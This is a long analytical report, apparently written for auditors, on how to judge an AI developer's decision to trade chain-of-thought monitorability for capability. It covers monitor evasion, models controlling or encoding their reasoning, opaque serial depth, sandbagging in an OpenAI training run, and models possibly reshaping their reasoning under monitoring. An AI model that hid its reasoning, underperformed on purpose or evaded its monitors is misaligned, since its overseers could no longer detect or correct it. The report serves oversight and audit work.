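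The framework also covers only models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around oversight. It concerns severe harm, for example more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. The invented company could decide that B's weaker monitoring did not create a risk on that scale and leave it out of the justification. This would be harder to defend under OpenAI's own risk tiers, because the second tier for loss of control includes the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring, although OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

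California's relevant law is Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. To comply with it, OpenAI publishes the same framework to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it says its Model Reports correspond to the Act's "Transparency Reports". OpenAI's description again mentions no duty to list rejected alternatives. An auditor can still use an account of procedures to work out which meetings should have taken place and ask for the minutes.

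OpenAI's internal reviews may leave better evidence. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a deployment, evaluating it further or strengthening its protections. Further evaluation usually means delay, and stronger protections usually cost money. If the leadership rejected either recommendation, it is a record of a rejected alternative, so the reviewer should ask for it separately from the final decision. But the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, which it could do without comparing two designs.

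The reviewer also needs the rules that were in force when the decision was made. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes how much OpenAI's controls changed in August 2026, and it would be unfair to judge a decision made that spring by the later rules.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Because "may" doesn't specify which decisions either body sees, an auditor should ask for a list. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This evaluation doesn't require a record of rejected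 designs, and the first review between stages happens after the research model already exists.

OpenAI's proposal of 28 September 2026 for training safety cases goes further. 卜 describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues, the team has to explain why its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate. Another team member then looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI said it was still putting these recommendations into practice internally.

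This would give an auditor much of what the invented company's record lacks. A written dissent with a written reply shows what the team knew at the time, and individual vetoes mean that the auditor can ask each leader why they let the run go ahead. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* doesn't list rejected alternatives among the things a case must contain. It also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A company has normally settled a model's architecture before that stage begins, so a safety case for the run would come too late to affect the choice between A and B. OpenAI could start the case when it chooses the architecture, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recommend, and require the dissenter to name the best design the team turned down.

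### Whether the decision-maker understood the choice

A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a complete set of documents is now weaker evidence of this, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI systems can write coherent-looking documents that no human understands. The team, which overlaps with the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case, proposes recording people's understanding of the system separately and testing it.

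The first of its two documents is an Understanding Basis, which justifies the company's understanding of the decision as a whole. It has to show that the safety argument is coherent, rests on evidence, and either agrees with outside sources or explains why it doesn't. It also has to identify simplifications that are strictly false and show that they are "true enough" for the decision. It calls these felicitous falsehoods, a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. The invented company relies on one when it treats planted bad actions as a substitute for real ones. If real misbehaviour is much harder to spot, the monitor may miss far more than 15% of it, so the company should have written down why it thought the substitute was good enough.

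The second document is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision. They support the claim by showing that they can explain the matter, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise their view. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. An auditor could test the head of research by asking her to predict, without notes, how the miss rate would change if the model worked unsupervised for twice as long. She may have had good reason to rely on her staff for the answer, but she should know whom she relied on.

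A reviewer can use several of the method's tools without adopting all of it. One is a list of defeaters, which are claims that would undermine the argument if true. For design B these might include a fault in the monitoring test, or evidence that A would have gained four points with more training. Barrett and colleagues also treat a decision-maker's unease as a possible sign of a defeater that nobody has yet put into words. OpenAI had such a sign when its testers said the GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

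In a pre-mortem, people assume the decision has already gone wrong and explain how. thezvi's summary of OpenAI's training guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* includes pre-mortems under the heading "Dissents (pre-mortems)". People who hesitate to oppose a popular design in a meeting may find it easier to describe an imagined failure.

The paper's treatment of framing may be its most useful part for a trade-off audit. A decision-maker has to describe how they framed the decision and explain why they chose that frame. The invented company framed its decision as a choice between A and B, and B looks reasonable if five points matter. If the company had asked for the safest way to reach 85 points by the end of the year, B would have been one of several candidates and the case for it would have been weaker. An auditor can ask the company to write a paragraph on how strong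 its argument would be under that second framing.

There is little evidence so far that the method works on real decisions. The researchers tried it on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that it could be applied in both cases and led them to revise the decision, the system and the safety argument. They devised tests for decision-makers but did not give them to anyone. The method could also become another form that an AI system fills in, which is a reason to hold the tests as live conversations.

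### Spotting a reason written afterwards

People often come to believe in better reasons for a decision than the ones they had when they made it, so an inaccurate account isn't necessarily a lie. The simplest check is to find the earliest document that gives the stated reason and compare its date with the last date on which the decision could have been changed. In the invented case, the trade-off claim first appears on 20 June, so it can't have been the written basis for a decision made on 12 March. The head of research may have made the argument aloud at the meeting, but someone will have to confirm that.

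Drafts show how a justification developed. Suppose an early version of the March minutes said the company chose B because it would be "ready by September", and the final version gave the five extra points as the reason instead. The company might have been able to finish earlier by spending more, but a higher score might have been impossible without B. The edit therefore changes which alternatives the reviewer has to test. It is also worth asking why someone cut a paragraph on alternatives between drafts, although the reason may only have been length.

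Official reports can also go through several versions. OpenAI says it will consider every six months whether to update the Model Reports of its most capable models, and that it will publish a changelog of material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days. A reviewer can compare these records with the decision. If the company relaxed a rule a month before making a decision that would have broken it, the changelog should give the date of the change and the company's stated reason.

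Budget requests are particularly good evidence because people write them to get money, without an audit in mind, and because a refusal usually has a name and a date on it. They also show whether the company took an alternative seriously enough to put a price on it. A refused request for OpenAI's wider monitoring, dated before August 2026, would show that the company chose to do without it. The absence of a request would prove less, since everyone may have known it was pointless to ask.

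The reviewer should interview people separately and before showing them the documents. A good opening question is which options were still being considered in the week before the decision. If five people remember a third design that the minutes omit, the minutes are probably incomplete. If all five give the same justification in the same words, they may have learned it from the same briefing. However, memory is unreliable after a year, and staff whose proposal was rejected may remember the case for it as stronger than it was, so interviews are most useful for finding out which documents to request.

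Records can be misleading. Staff who expect an audit may write minutes for the auditor and have the real argument off the record. Someone can also alter a file later. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping transcripts of AI agents' activity in write-once storage, which nobody can edit afterwards. The company could store its own decision memos the same way at almost no cost.

A reason the company thought of only in June may still be correct, because whether B's loss was necessary depends on what else the company could have built. But the late date shows that nobody had tested the claim when it could have changed the outcome, and the reviewer should not give it extra credit as if it had guided the decision.

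### David Robinson's account

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* dates his Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", to 3 October. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. thezvi, who quotes the essay at length, adds that Robinson was the lead writer of the Astra system card. These roles made him unusually well placed to know how OpenAI turns its internal evidence into a public justification.

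Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, finds the problems and then strengthens the safeguards. He argues that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that they grow as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in flying aircraft safely or preventing reactor meltdowns.

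OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said, in a reply reported by Voice of Sikkim, that the company tries to keep its models from outgrowing its ability to control and protect them, and that it will interrupt training or withhold a model if it has to slow down. OpenAI had done both in the preceding weeks, including cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These actions show that it does sometimes slow down, but they don't answer the charge that it relies on failures to find out when it should. Joshua Achiam, who also works at OpenAI, conceded more. He called the core of Robinson's critique, that safety engineering from other fields hasn't taken enough root in AI safety, "substantial and correct". His concession carries some weight because he has no obvious interest in making it.

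Robinson's account has limits as evidence in a trade-off audit. He had hired a public relations firm, though he said he alone decided to speak out, and his grievance as a former employee may colour what he remembers. More importantly, he describes a culture, and his argument does not depend on any one choice between two designs. He also says the need for outside safety expertise is new because today's systems are far more dangerous than those of even six months earlier. An auditor who used his testimony to criticise a decision from 2025 would be going beyond what he said.

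California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, makes a similar complaint. ITPro quotes the state's attorney general as alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety and accountability. The allegation comes from one party to a dispute and may rest partly on the same public events, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation of Robinson's account. The case could become more useful to auditors if it makes internal documents public.

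Robinson would be most useful as a witness on particular documents. An auditor could ask when the people writing a system card first learned of a design decision that made the model harder to monitor, whether anyone gave them results for another design, and who asked for changes between drafts. Former employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, so the auditor should ask the company for a written release before the interview.

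### Costs chosen and costs incurred by mistake

Robinson's criticism of iterative deployment also points to a problem in classifying safety losses. A company that expects to discover faults after release will know about fewer of them when it decides, and can describe more of its losses as mistakes. An auditor needs to separate the losses the company knowingly accepted from those it didn't foresee, because the auditor can test the company's justification only for losses it chose to accept.

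Whether the company chose the loss or made a mistake usually depends on when someone there first knew of it. If the invented company measured B's miss rate on 5 March and committed itself on 12 March, it chose the loss. If it ran the test only in May, after training had begun, the loss started as a mistake and became a choice when the company decided to carry on. Likewise, if it discovered the loss only after release, the decision to audit is the one to leave the model in use. The alternatives also depend on the date. In March the company could still have kept A, but in May it would have had to pay for retraining, and after release it would have had to withdraw a product.

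Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, made a similar distinction in the discussion of Robinson's essay that thezvi collected. He accepts that a company should learn from experience what it can't learn any other way, but objects to shipping products with known flaws when this speeds up releases and not learning. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that iterative deployment had been "a massive success", and that if scaling much further is now too dangerous, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment. The two positions may be compatible for an unexpected fault, but only Brundage's gives an auditor a test, which is to ask what the company expected to learn from the release that it did not already know.

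A company's failure to measure a loss is easier to excuse if nobody could have foreseen the loss than if nobody wanted to know about it. To tell which was the case, the auditor can look at what the decision-makers had already read, written or been warned about. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which in July 2025 asked developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. OpenAI therefore could not plausibly claim to have been unaware of the danger when making a later decision, though it could still say that it had tested for a loss and underestimated it.

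TNW reported in September 2026 that OpenAI may have deliberately limited the visibility of Astra's reasoning to improve the model's capabilities. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and Pachocki complained of "confused reporting". The public evidence did not show whether OpenAI had chosen to reduce visibility, accepted the reduction as a side effect or discovered it late. A dated comparison of two designs, made before the main training run, could have answered this question quickly.

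An experiment can sometimes identify the cause of a loss when the documents don't. OpenAI's September guidelines call for targeted ablation experiments after a serious incident, in which researchers remove one element of the training and see whether the bad behaviour goes away. The same technique could show whether B became harder to monitor because of its architecture or because a grader had accidentally penalised honest reasoning. If the grader was the cause, the company's claim of a trade-off is wrong, since it could have fixed the grader and kept the five points.

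## Measuring what was lost and what was gained

According to the invented company's decision record, missed bad actions rose from 5% to 15% and the capability score rose from 80 to 85. Before looking for a better design, the auditor has to find out whether both changes are real, how large they are and how the company measured them. This is difficult for monitorability, for example, because researchers have proposed several ways to measure it and disagree about which should count.

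### Five conditions for monitoring a chain of thought

A monitor can miss a bad action because it is weak or because the reasoning it reads is garbled, misleading or absent. Davies and Bearman (2026) name five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They propose that developers regularly publish one indicator for each condition.

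| Condition | Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Third-party access and architecture specifications | Raw reasoning text and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | Naturalness | Average legibility, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
| It reflects the model's actual computation | Faithfulness | Scores on a suite of tests, before and after the later stages of training |
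| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | Share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitor |
| Reading it helps more than watching actions alone | Uplift | Results for monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or both |

Each condition depends on the one before it, so the first that fails shows where monitoring broke down. The hypothetical company measured only detection. If B's legibility score is also much lower than A's, the monitor probably can't read the text well, and the company could try to keep it readable. If legibility is unchanged, the text may omit the important part of the reasoning, which is harder to fix.

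Faithfulness needs several tests because a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways. The model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. Researchers check for this by planting a cue, such as a hint at the answer, and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it. The model may also use the text only to support computation inside its layers, so researchers alter parts of the text and see whether performance falls as expected. Finally, the model may encode information in its choice of words, in which case rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning should hurt performance.

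A chain of thought doesn't have to be completely faithful to be useful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow the reasoning. The researchers therefore care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability. For an auditor, a lower faithfulness score is a reason to check whether detection got worse, but it doesn't by itself establish a loss of protection.

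Davies and Bearman used the five indicators to audit what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. All three companies got a "full" mark for uplift and a "partial" mark for each of the other indicators. A partial mark typically meant the company had covered only one domain or method, published the results in a research paper instead of a system card, or given summaries instead of raw data. The companies also used different tasks and definitions, so readers can't rank them by their published figures.

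The full marks for uplift are less reassuring than they look. Davies and Bearman chose the indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how easily an outsider could verify the result. Uplift scored 2 on ease of verification, the lowest of any indicator they selected. They asked roughly ten researchers for comments, but no one else scored the candidates independently, so small differences between scores mean little.

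Their selection is also better suited to outsiders than to an auditor with inside access. They gave training pressure on the chain of thought the highest score for informativeness but left it out, largely because nobody outside the company can verify it. An auditor who can read the training code should include it, since it may explain why B became harder to monitor.

Uplift is the gain in detection from reading the chain of thought as well as the actions, and a smaller uplift doesn't always mean that protection was lost. Suppose a monitor that sees only actions catches 70% of the bad ones under either design, and reading the chain of thought adds 25 points for A and 15 for B. B's smaller uplift is a real loss in this case, because the monitor catches 85% of bad actions under B and 95% under A. But uplift also shrinks when monitors get better at judging actions alone, which doesn't reduce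 protection. The auditor should always ask for the detection rates from which the company calculated the uplift.

Detection rates for two designs are comparable only at the same rate of false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything catches every bad action. OpenAI's researchers use a score called g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases the monitor flags by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026, *Monitorability as a Free Gift*). If the monitor in the invented example wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, A scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and B scores 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81. The company could get B's detection rate back to 95% by setting the monitor to flag more actions. If it then flagged 20% of harmless actions, B's score would fall to 0.76, and staff would have four times as many false alarms to check.

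### Testing whether a model can control its reasoning

A model that can choose what appears in its chain of thought could leave out its intentions. CoT-Control, a test suite released in March 2026, measures this ability indirectly. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes how researchers pair a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or avoid a certain keyword. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction, and a low score is good for monitoring.

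OpenAI reports that current frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on controlling their reasoning, based on tests of 13 models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, published when the study came out, gave a higher maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's range may leave out that score because it covers "current" models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already an older one. When the researchers asked models to control their final answers instead, the models complied 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. Models often acknowledged that they were breaking the rule and kept breaking it. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote that it had already used the word and then used it four more times.

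Larger open models had somewhat more control over their reasoning. Control fell as models reasoned for longer, and in one small open model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores by up to four percentage points. The researchers did not test whether further training (fine-tuning) could improve this control.

Obeying an instruction about lower-case letters is also quite different from hiding a plan, and OpenAI calls the tasks practical proxies. A low score makes one cause of lost monitorability less likely but does not rule out others, such as training pressure on the reasoning text. A high score shows an ability that the model may never use to deceive anyone.

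The March results are already out of date for the newest models. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI found substantially more control in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessors, and that Anthropic found slightly more in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier Mythos model. An auditor needs scores for the designs under review, measured at the reasoning length they use in practice.

### Opaque serial depth

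All these tests need a trained model. A company choosing an architecture needs a measure it can apply earlier, and the main candidate is opaque serial depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. "Serial" means that each step needs the result of the one before. Planning a complicated act of sabotage probably takes many such steps, so a model with little opaque serial depth would have to write some of the plan down.

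A model's depth is the largest number of layers its reasoning can pass through before it has to go through a written word. A model with four layers that writes one word after each pass has a depth of four, however much it writes. If its designers make the data pass through all four layers three times before each word, the depth becomes 4 × 3 = 12. If they instead let the model feed its internal state back into the first layer for 1,000 steps, the depth becomes 4 × 1,000 = 4,000. Having the model write words alongside those steps doesn't reduce the depth, because the reasoning can still bypass them.

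Layers are a poor unit for comparing unusual designs, because engineers don't agree on what counts as one. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from Redwood Research, instead counts steps of elementary operations, each of which combines two numbers into one. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. For Gemma3-1B, a small open model from Google, Redwood Research counts 22 layers of at most 73 steps each, four layers of at most 79 each, and 32 further steps to choose a word. The total is at most (22 × 73) + (4 × 79) + 32 = 1,954 steps.

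The researchers also had to define which intermediate steps count as readable. Roughly, the model must have learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, and its designers must not have added symbols without a human meaning or rebuilt the model to treat words as a code for something else. A model designed to reason in invented symbols therefore has a high depth, even though it writes all of them down.

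A company can calculate the depth before training because it depends on the architecture, the planned training method and how the company plans to run the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning and prompting don't change it. The invented company could have calculated it for both designs before the meeting on 12 March. If B was much deeper than A, the company had reason to expect a loss of monitorability before measuring it. If the depths were about equal, extra depth is unlikely to explain the loss, and the auditor should look at the training.

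Redwood estimates that ordinary scaling multiplies model depth by about 1.22 each year, based on how depth has grown with model size among open models. At that rate, depth doubles every three to four years. A company that runs the whole stack of layers twice gets the same increase from a single design decision.

The measure stays the same even if a model's chain of thought turns to gibberish during training, a limitation the researchers accept so that they can calculate it early. It also overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model that performs long but very simple calculations to keep its numbers in range. Each calculation takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so no planning can be hidden in them, but together they add 12,200 steps. An auditor given a high figure should ask which operations produce it.

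### Letting outsiders verify the depth

A depth figure is of limited use to the public unless someone independent can check it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to work with third-party evaluators on regular reports of the depth of their most capable models. The evaluators wouldn't have to see the architecture. Redwood thinks employee interviews, plus a way for staff to report false claims to the evaluator, could be enough.

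To make the figures comparable, Redwood suggests that companies calculate the depth of a published open model by the same method and report their own model's depth as a multiple of that figure. For example, a company might disclose that design B is three times as deep as a certain open model. This gives an auditor a lot of information while revealing less to competitors.

The reports would cover general-purpose internal models, including research prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Including prototypes helps a trade-off audit because a rejected design may never have got past that stage. The reports would still omit designs that a company abandoned after a small trial, so a developer could follow the proposal in full without reporting the alternative that mattered most.

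Redwood also wants companies to share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. In one kind of experiment, testers ask a model to covertly complete a harmful side task while it does its main work. They try a simple prompt first, then an optimised one, and then repeat the test after training the model to avoid detection. Each company would also publish a policy on how it weighs performance against monitorability in its architecture research. An auditor could check a decision like the choice of B against that policy.

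### Judging by test results or by architecture

Safety researchers disagree about whether companies should commit to a measured standard of monitorability or to avoiding certain architectures. Supporters of measurement argue that opaque reasoning is dangerous only if it lets a model get past the people and systems overseeing it. They would have a company test the model on difficult sabotage tasks, make serious efforts to help it succeed, and use the model only if the monitor still catches the sabotage. A model with any architecture could pass, and the company could use tools that analyse the model's internal state to make up for a less readable chain of thought.

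Supporters of an architecture rule reply that this evidence comes too late. By the time a company can run the tests, it has paid for the training and its staff want to release the model. People will argue over whether the testers tried hard enough or too hard, and those in favour of release will probably win. The tests also cover only misbehaviour that someone has already thought of, whereas people reading a chain of thought sometimes notice things they weren't looking for. And a new architecture might do little harm at first but make monitorability fall faster with each generation, so that the company already depends on the architecture by the time the results are clear.

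The strongest argument for measurement is that a manager is more likely to give up a promising design after seeing that it damages monitoring than after hearing a theoretical warning. A rule about architecture could also forbid a harmless design, or allow one whose training had ruined its chain of thought.

Redwood describes opaque serial depth as a complement to direct measurement. Davies and Bearman report that Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers who defined the measure, and a co-author have argued for preserving transparent architectures and for requiring developers to show that any departure from them does not reduce monitorability.

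An auditor reviewing one past decision has good reason to use both depth and tests on trained models, and doesn't have to settle which rule the industry should adopt. Depth shows what the company could have known when it chose the architecture. Only tests on trained models can show how much protection it lost, so the auditor can't conclude from depth alone that the loss outweighed the gain.

### Separating performance, running cost and time

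The auditor should examine the capability gain as closely as the loss in safety. Each design's running cost should include any monitor, and the auditor should record an earlier release and faster answers to users as separate gains. To measure the difference in release dates, the auditor can compare when each design was due to be ready in schedules drawn up before the decision.

Companies often describe one kind of gain as another. The invented company claims only that B performs better, but a reasoning model's score depends heavily on how much it writes before answering. Suppose A, given twice the computing on each question, scores 84 and misses only 4% of bad actions. The company could then have had four of its five extra points without the loss of safety, and B's advantage for those four points would be that it is cheaper to run.

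The auditor therefore needs two comparisons. For the comparison at equal compute, the company gives both designs the same compute for each task, which shows whether B performs better because of its design or because it uses more compute. For the comparison at equal performance, the company adjusts how much each model reasons until they score the same, then compares their misses and cost. B could look better in one comparison and A in the other even if all the measurements are correct, so a company that presents only one gives an incomplete answer.

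Equal performance also matters because models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, as OpenAI found in its 2025 study. If the company tested A at high reasoning effort and B at low effort, part of B's loss may come from the effort setting rather than the design, and the company could reduce that part without building anything new.

### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's study is the best published example of both comparisons. Its evaluations cover 24 test environments and use three methods. In the first, researchers change the model's task, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can identify from the model's reasoning why its behaviour changed. In the second, they choose problems that can be solved in only a few ways and check whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. In the third, they check whether the monitor can predict a property of the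 result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train every model in their family, from smallest to largest, on the same maths, science and coding tasks. They measured capability with GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and CodeForces (competitive programming). To compare models at exactly the same capability, they interpolated each model's monitorability between the reasoning effort levels they had tested.

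In this study, OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra computing needed and the capability lost when a smaller model at higher reasoning effort replaces a large one at low effort. The smaller model was generally easier to monitor, even when the large model got extra computing to reason for longer. An auditor should report the extra computing and the lost capability separately, since a company can buy more computing but may have no way to recover the capability.

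The size of the tax depends on the models and on the level of capability, so the invented company has to measure its own tax rather than take a figure from OpenAI's study. It should train each design more than once if it can afford to. OpenAI's medium-sized model differed noticeably from the others in monitorability, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was chance because they had trained each size only once.

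An auditor also should not assume that a gain in capability always reduces monitorability. Xiong and colleagues trained two small open models on maths, code, science and instruction-following tasks and found no consistent link between capability and monitorability. The choice of training data made a large difference. Without instruction-following data, peak monitorability on the g-mean² scale was 0.54 for one model and 0.42 for the other. With a final stage of training on that data, it was 0.64 and 0.57. The extra stage also meant more training, and the models had only 4 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the result may not carry over to a frontier system. Still, it gives an auditor reason to ask whether the invented company tried different training data before concluding that the five-point gain required the loss.

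### How certain is a ten-point fall?

Suppose the invented company planted 200 bad actions in each model's work. The monitor caught 190 of A's and 170 of B's, which gives the reported rates of 95% and 85%. Another set of 200 would have given slightly different results, so the auditor should calculate how much the ten-point difference could vary by chance.

The standard error of the difference, which measures its typical random variation, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 5.8 points, so the interval runs from about 4 to 16 points. If the company repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

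The number of planted actions matters a great deal, even when the detection rates stay the same:

| Planted actions per design | Missed, A and B | Measured fall | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 and 6 | 10 points | −3 to 23 points |
| 200 | 10 and 30 | 10 points | 4 to 16 points |
| 1,000 | 50 and 150 | 10 points | 7 to 13 points |

With 40 actions for each design, the auditor couldn't rule out that B is as easy to monitor as A. With 200, the auditor may write: "In this test the monitor missed more of B's planted actions than A's. The measured difference was 10 percentage points, with a range of about 4 to 16 from sampling error alone." The claim that misses tripled needs more caution, because the same data are consistent with B's misses being anywhere from about 1.5 to 6 times A's.

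B's miss rate is also uncertain, with an interval of about 10% to 20%. According to its minutes, the company would reopen the decision at 20%, so B may already be close to that point. A larger test would be an easy way to find out.

The capability gain also needs an interval, though companies rarely volunteer one. If the invented test has 100 questions, the interval for the five-point gain runs from about −6 to 16, so the company may have accepted a real safety loss without gaining any capability. With 2,000 questions, the interval would be about 3 to 7. These calculations treat the two sets of results as independent. If both models answered the same questions, the auditor should compare them question by question, which usually gives a narrower interval.

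An interval like this accounts only for sampling error, not for the difference between planted and real misbehaviour or the variation between training runs. It will also be too narrow if the 200 actions are ten scenarios with twenty small variations each, because the monitor will tend to catch or miss all the variations of a scenario together. And if the company tests 24 environments separately, it should expect about one to show a "significant" change even if nothing has changed.

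OpenAI has published a case in which an apparent drop in monitorability during a large reinforcement learning run was mostly noise. The test that showed the drop gave the model a reason to sandbag, or do badly on purpose, and scored the monitor on the problems where the model seemed to have done so. Late in the run the model had largely stopped sandbagging, so most of the remaining problems were ones it had got wrong by accident, and the monitor lost points for not detecting sandbagging on them.

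Guan and colleagues split their samples so that a lucky result couldn't both select a problem and inflate its score. For each problem, they had 30 answers with the incentive and 30 without. They used 60% of these to decide whether the incentive had an effect and the rest to score the monitor. From about step 600 of the run, fewer than 10% of the problems passed the check for an effect, and under the team's rules the result was too unreliable to report. An auditor should ask how a company chose the cases behind its figures, and should count a missing result as unknown, not as evidence that monitorability held up.

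### How accurate figures can mislead

A company can easily hide a safety loss by choosing a convenient baseline. If the invented company's previous model allowed 20% of bad actions past the monitor, the company could truthfully announce that B was an improvement on that model. The right baseline is the best option the company had when it decided, which on the record so far is A.

Adjustments can have a similar effect. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon no better at controlling its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. This adjustment is sensible for studying what causes a change. But models tend to have more control over short reasoning, so if a new model reasons more briefly, the adjustment removes a loss that the monitor will face in practice. The auditor should ask for the unadjusted figure too.

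Companies can also measure a model under conditions where it does well. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its chain of thought only 0.3% of the time when OpenAI measured it at a length of 10,000 characters. Since control declines with length, the rate may be higher on short tasks. Averages can also hide weak spots. OpenAI described its models as very monitorable in general, yet found very low monitorability on a test of whether their reasoning revealed sycophancy. If the invented company plans to use B mainly for short tasks, it should report misses on those tasks separately.

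A developer may also use an improvement in one safety measure to excuse a loss in another. B might refuse more dangerous requests than A, but that doesn't help the monitor detect when B secretly alters a file. The two changes affect different dangers, so the auditor should report them separately, ask whether the developer could have made the improvement without the loss, and check how the developer measured the improvement. OpenAI warns that if models learn to reshape their reasoning when they detect monitoring, evaluations could overestimate how safe they are. If B's better safety scores depend on reading its chain of thought, the loss of monitorability makes those scores less trustworthy.

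## Drawing up the alternatives and finding out who controls them

The list of alternatives often determines the verdict, because any loss looks necessary if the list contains nothing better. The invented company's minutes of 12 March list only one alternative to design B, keeping design A. Since A scores five points lower, a reviewer who accepts that list will conclude that the company had to let more bad actions through to gain those points. That conclusion could be wrong even if every figure in the minutes is correct.

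The auditor has to draw up their own list of alternatives. They write down what the company wanted to achieve, work through the kinds of option it had, ask people who weren't involved in the decision to suggest more, and record why the company dropped each one. They also have to find out who could have made each option happen.

Regulators in other fields have long had to do the same. Three of their systems are useful to an AI auditor: American environmental review, the European Union's authorisation of dangerous chemicals, and American review of risky pathogen research.

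### Writing the purpose without naming the design

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to consider alternatives before approving major projects that would significantly affect the environment. In *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that an agency must answer three questions in order: what the project is for, what the reasonable alternatives are given that purpose, and how far to explore each of them. A mistake about the purpose will lead to mistakes in the other two answers.

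The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam Sugar Creek and use the new lake to supply both itself and a neighbouring rural water district. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which had to issue the permit, studied only single sources that could supply both. The Corps had not written down that the project's purpose was to supply both from a single source, so the lower court had to infer it. Local objectors pointed out that Marion could connect its treatment plant to an existing pipeline from another lake, seven miles away, whereas the site of the new lake was twelve miles away.

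The judges thought the Corps might well be right that one source was best, but the Corps had never tested the idea. The record contained no figures to support its claim that two projects would cost more than one. The judges ruled against the Corps because it had defined the purpose so narrowly that it excluded a whole category of reasonable alternatives.

An AI company can do the same without noticing. The invented company framed its decision as a choice between A and B, which allowed only two answers. A better purpose would be "have a model that scores about 85 by the end of the year, at a cost the company can bear, with as few missed bad actions as possible". The figure of 85 also needs checking, because it is only B's score. If a plan from January set a target of 83, the purpose should use 83, and the auditor should reconsider options that fall just short of B.

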